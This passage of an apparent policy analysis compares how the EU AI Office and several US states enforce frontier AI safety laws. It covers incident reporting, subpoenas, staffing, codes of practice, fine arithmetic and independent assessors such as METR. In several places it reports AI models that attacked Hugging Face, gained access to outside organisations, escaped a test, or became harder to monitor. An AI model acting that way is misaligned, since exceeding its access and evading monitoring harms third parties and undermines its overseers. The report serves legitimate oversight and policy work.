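Cal OES runs a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office reports to the legislature and the governor, but it must by law leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security (CounselStack). Employees could fill some of the gaps, but late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which whistleblowers the law protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing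 New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, for complaints from the public, and for companies that build on someone else's model.

Once a state knows about an incident, it can demand more information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear whether he is investigating possible breaches of SB 53. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had sent OpenAI a subpoena five weeks earlier, even though Alabama had no frontier AI law to rely on. Ordinary investigative powers may therefore be enough to get documents about a known incident, but they don't help with an incident that nobody has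 disclosed.

New York has opened registration for large frontier developers before its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its officials will therefore start with a list of the companies that consider themselves covered, which gives them an advantage over California's.

### What the AI Office has done since August

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers over providers of general-purpose models, in rising order of severity:

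1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can require documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. The formal steps that have become public since then all use the first power:

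| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late August | Requests for information to more than 30 providers |
| By mid-October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring |
| November | Further questions to both companies about their incidents |

Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Forkast gives 29 August, and Mills (2026) gives 1 September in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The Office may have sent them in batches. The requests covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency, and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

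In October, the EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. It sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

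A Commission spokesman warned journalists on 11 September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The warning was not a formal step, and the Office has announced no evaluation under Article 92, order under Article 93 or fine.

Four months is short for a case of this kind. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023. None of those early proceedings led to a fine in the first year, Christoph notes, but platforms began to take compliance more seriously. Experts also dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all, which could slow the AI Office down. One difficulty may be that the Act governs models on the EU market, and one of the models that attacked Hugging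 Face was unreleased.

### Expertise

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Most of the office's current staff do other work. Its safety unit is about a quarter of the recommended size, though other staff handle copyright and transparency.

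The workload can be estimated from a recent outside assessment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on one question at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. If the AI Office examined one question in that depth at each of 30 providers, it would need

```
30 providers × 27.5 person-weeks = 825 person-weeks
825 person-weeks ÷ 40 staff      ≈ 21 weeks
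```

The whole safety unit would have no time for anything else during those five months. The Office will have to pick a few companies and questions to check, and accept most other answers largely on trust.

The Commission has advertised 40 new contract posts in two of the AI Office's units, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office's work. Filling the posts may take a while. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described recruitment problems soon after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had started with more than double the Office's budget.

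California's attorney general said in February that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through a new AI oversight programme (The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). The programme might have to judge allegations like one made that month by the Midas Project, the watchdog group that later made the September complaint against OpenAI. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards the company's own safety framework required.

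OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The dispute was about when the company's framework required special protections against a model deceiving people or sabotaging research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said these were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed it couldn't. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests.

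To bring a case, the attorney general would have to establish what the framework meant, then show that OpenAI's substitute tests were inadequate or didn't matter. A lawyer without technical help could do the first but probably not the second. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### How a code of practice makes a duty checkable

A code of practice can reduce the amount of judgement an enforcer needs. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but a company and a regulator could disagree about what delay is undue. The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaces the phrase with deadlines for a first report, so an official can check compliance by comparing two dates. The deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five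 for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

The code works in four stages:

1. The law sets a broad duty.
2. The code names a specific action that fulfils it.
3. A provider signs the code, or shows that it complies in another way.
4. The regulator checks whether the provider did what the code says.

Signing the code is voluntary. The AI Act imposes the binding duty, and the code describes what the regulator will accept. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories get more trust, while companies that don't sign, most notably Meta, can expect more requests and more detailed ones. This gives the Office a mild sanction it can use without opening a formal case.

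California has no common code, so the attorney general has to interpret a different framework for each large developer. With a common code, someone could at least have settled the meaning of OpenAI's disputed sentence before the model came out.

However, a provider can complete a checkable step without achieving its purpose. For example, it can file its incident report on the fifth day and leave out the cause of the breach. Christoph worries that the EU's system could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but contains little information about safety. The Office needs its power to evaluate models partly to find out when this has happened.

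### Access to the system

A company's documents show what it chose to test and record. Somebody has to test the model to learn whether it behaves as they describe, and those tests should preferably include versions without the public product's filters.

The AI Office has this power on paper, and a provider that refuses access can be fined. California's agencies have no comparable power under SB 53. The vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required yearly audits by outsiders. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2025 draft of SB 53 also included audits, but delayed them so that an auditing industry could grow. The final law left audits out.

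Illinois has brought the idea back. Large frontier developers there must have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits' usefulness will depend on whether auditors can see original test records and run their own tests. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a safety framework and follows its written procedures would add little to what California already gets.

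### Does a small chance of a fine deter anyone?

Suppose a company with €10 billion in annual turnover has a 5% chance of being caught if it breaks the rules. If the penalty is always the maximum, the expected cost of a breach is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it:

```
EU           5% × 3% × €10 billion = €15 million
California   5% × $1 million       = $50,000
```

Suppose that complying takes 20 specialists at 250,000 a year each, plus 1 million for outside tests, for a total of 6 million in either euros or dollars. A company that cared only about money would comply with the EU's rule, because €6 million is less than €15 million, and would do so even if its chance of being caught were only a little above 2%. It would ignore California's rule, because $50,000 is far less than $6 million.

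California's $1 million cap applies to each violation, as O'Melveny points out, so a court could impose more in total. But at a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost would reach $6 million only if the company faced the maximum penalty for 120 violations. New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million.

The chance of being caught varies with the offence. A missing report is easy to spot. If a company has a 90% chance of being penalized for one, the expected cost is $900,000, probably much more than the cost of writing the report. California's penalty is therefore large enough to get documents published, but much too small to deter a company from hiding a bad test result that only a few employees know about.

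The calculation leaves out several costs of being caught, such as losing access to a market, which can cost more than any fine. If our company earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU and has to withdraw its models for three months, it loses about €625 million in sales. Even a 1% chance of that adds about €6 million to the expected cost. China's regulator has already had apps removed from app stores for breaking its labelling rules.

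Reputation matters too, since customers may leave and employees may resign. A regulator's finding can also help private plaintiffs in court, and one investigation tends to attract others. By early October, OpenAI faced subpoenas from two states and a reported Federal Trade Commission inquiry, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

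Other factors left out of this estimate weaken deterrence. Regulators don't have to impose the maximum, and a fine of 0.3% would cut the expected fine in the EU to €1.5 million. Compliance can also cost far more than salaries and tests if it delays a product. If a model brings in €2 billion a year, a two-week delay to its release costs the company about €77 million, five times the expected fine at the maximum rate. For a company racing its rivals, the power to restrict a model may deter more than the fine, because a restriction takes away the revenue that made rushing worthwhile.

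Daily penalties are another way to increase what a company could lose by breaking the rule. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. A breach that lasted 90 days could cost $22.5 million, or an expected $1.1 million at a 5% chance of detection. The expected penalty is still below the assumed cost of compliance, but it grows every day the company waits to fix the problem.

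### Independence and the outside assessors

Regulators need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies or may want to. The *Trust but Verify* report, which GovAI researchers helped to write, lists one writer as having since joined Cal OES, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI. Such moves bring badly needed skill into government, but an official who hopes to work for a company later has a reason not to antagonise it. At the AI Office, a case against an American developer may also compete with other goals, because the Office belongs to the Commission, which promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates with Washington.

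Outside assessors can supply some of the expertise and access that public bodies lack. For example, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much faster Anthropic is improving its models now that AI does part of the research. Faster progress gives enforcement bodies less time to act between a warning sign and a dangerous model.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March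 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

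A reader therefore knows roughly what is missing but can't judge how much it matters. This is a serious limitation because the estimate depends on how the evidence is interpreted. One benchmark gave 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR says much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

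METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A regulator would want to hear about such a disagreement. METR can publish it, but can't make the company respond.

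The company also decides what assessors may look at. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigate the Hugging Face hack, it limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They could therefore describe what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had ignored warnings.

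A public body could remove some of these limits without publishing anyone's secrets. It could require a developer to admit an assessor, and it could set the questions itself and read the unredacted report in confidence. The AI Office's power to appoint independent experts comes close to this. An open letter to EU leaders in November asked for more capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

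### Permanence

An enforcement body needs lasting authority, because a company can outlast an enforcer whose authority might disappear. The US federal duty to report large training runs ended when a new president revoked the executive order it was based on. Statutes are harder to undo, which gives enforcers in the EU and the US states an advantage. The Schatz-Warner bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, but Congress hasn't passed it.

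Congress could still replace state laws with a federal rule. Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI, citing its failure to agree on data protection. SB 53 already allows a milder form of federal replacement by letting Cal OES recognise a federal incident-reporting standard at least roughly equivalent to the state's own, which would spare companies from reporting twice.

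An enforcement body also needs to keep its staff. An expert who leaves halfway through an investigation takes knowledge that isn't in the files, and many of the AI Office's new posts are contract positions. METR's assessment had the same weakness, since its access ended after eleven weeks and Anthropic can decide whether to invite it back.

### Objections to enforcing rules at all

Critics of AI regulation object to its cost, especially for smaller firms. Much of that cost is fixed. A $2 million annual audit would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.004% for one that earns $50 billion. The EU's fines are also uneven on paper. The €15 million alternative would be three-quarters of the turnover of a firm that earns €20 million, while the largest companies can never pay more than 3% of theirs.

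The American states answer this objection by exempting most firms. California's heavier duties, like New York's, apply only to firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the company in the audit example is about the smallest that would face them. The EU has no such exemption for general-purpose models, but its fines must be proportionate, and a small provider would be very unlikely to get the maximum. Small firms can also manage the lighter duties. Four published training summaries before any large developer did. Their complaint is stronger for expensive duties, such as repeated outside evaluation, but the EU mostly reserves those for models with systemic risk.

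A second complaint is that state laws are creating a patchwork. After a serious incident, a developer may have 15 days to report it in California, 72 hours in New York and five days under the EU's code, and each defines "incident" differently. The deadlines are a minor nuisance, because the developer can meet all three by using the shortest. The definitions are a bigger problem, because lawyers have to apply each one to the same facts while engineers are still working out what happened.

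A single federal law would solve this, and Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, still thinks federal regulation is the better way. But the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and removing the state rules before Congress agrees on one would leave no binding duties. The patchwork may also be useful for a few years, since it will show whether Illinois's audits and New York's register work.

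Others doubt that legislators know enough to write good rules. AEI favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a code of practice, which regulators and companies can revise without a new law. Opponents of SB 1047 went further and called its concerns hypothetical. Since the Hugging Face hack, the risk that a model will escape a test and attack another company is no longer hypothetical, though nothing close to the mass casualties that the bill also addressed has happened.

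The last objection is that these laws only require what the industry already does. Even supporters of SB 53 partly agree. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says the law sets a low minimum standard, since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary. Cal OES replies that major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

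A rule can also hold a company to a safety promise it later wants to drop. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger points, according to KQED. SB 53 offers little protection against this, because developers can rewrite their own frameworks. EU rules offer more, because a company that leaves the code of practice must still meet the AI Act's duties and show the AI Office how it does so.
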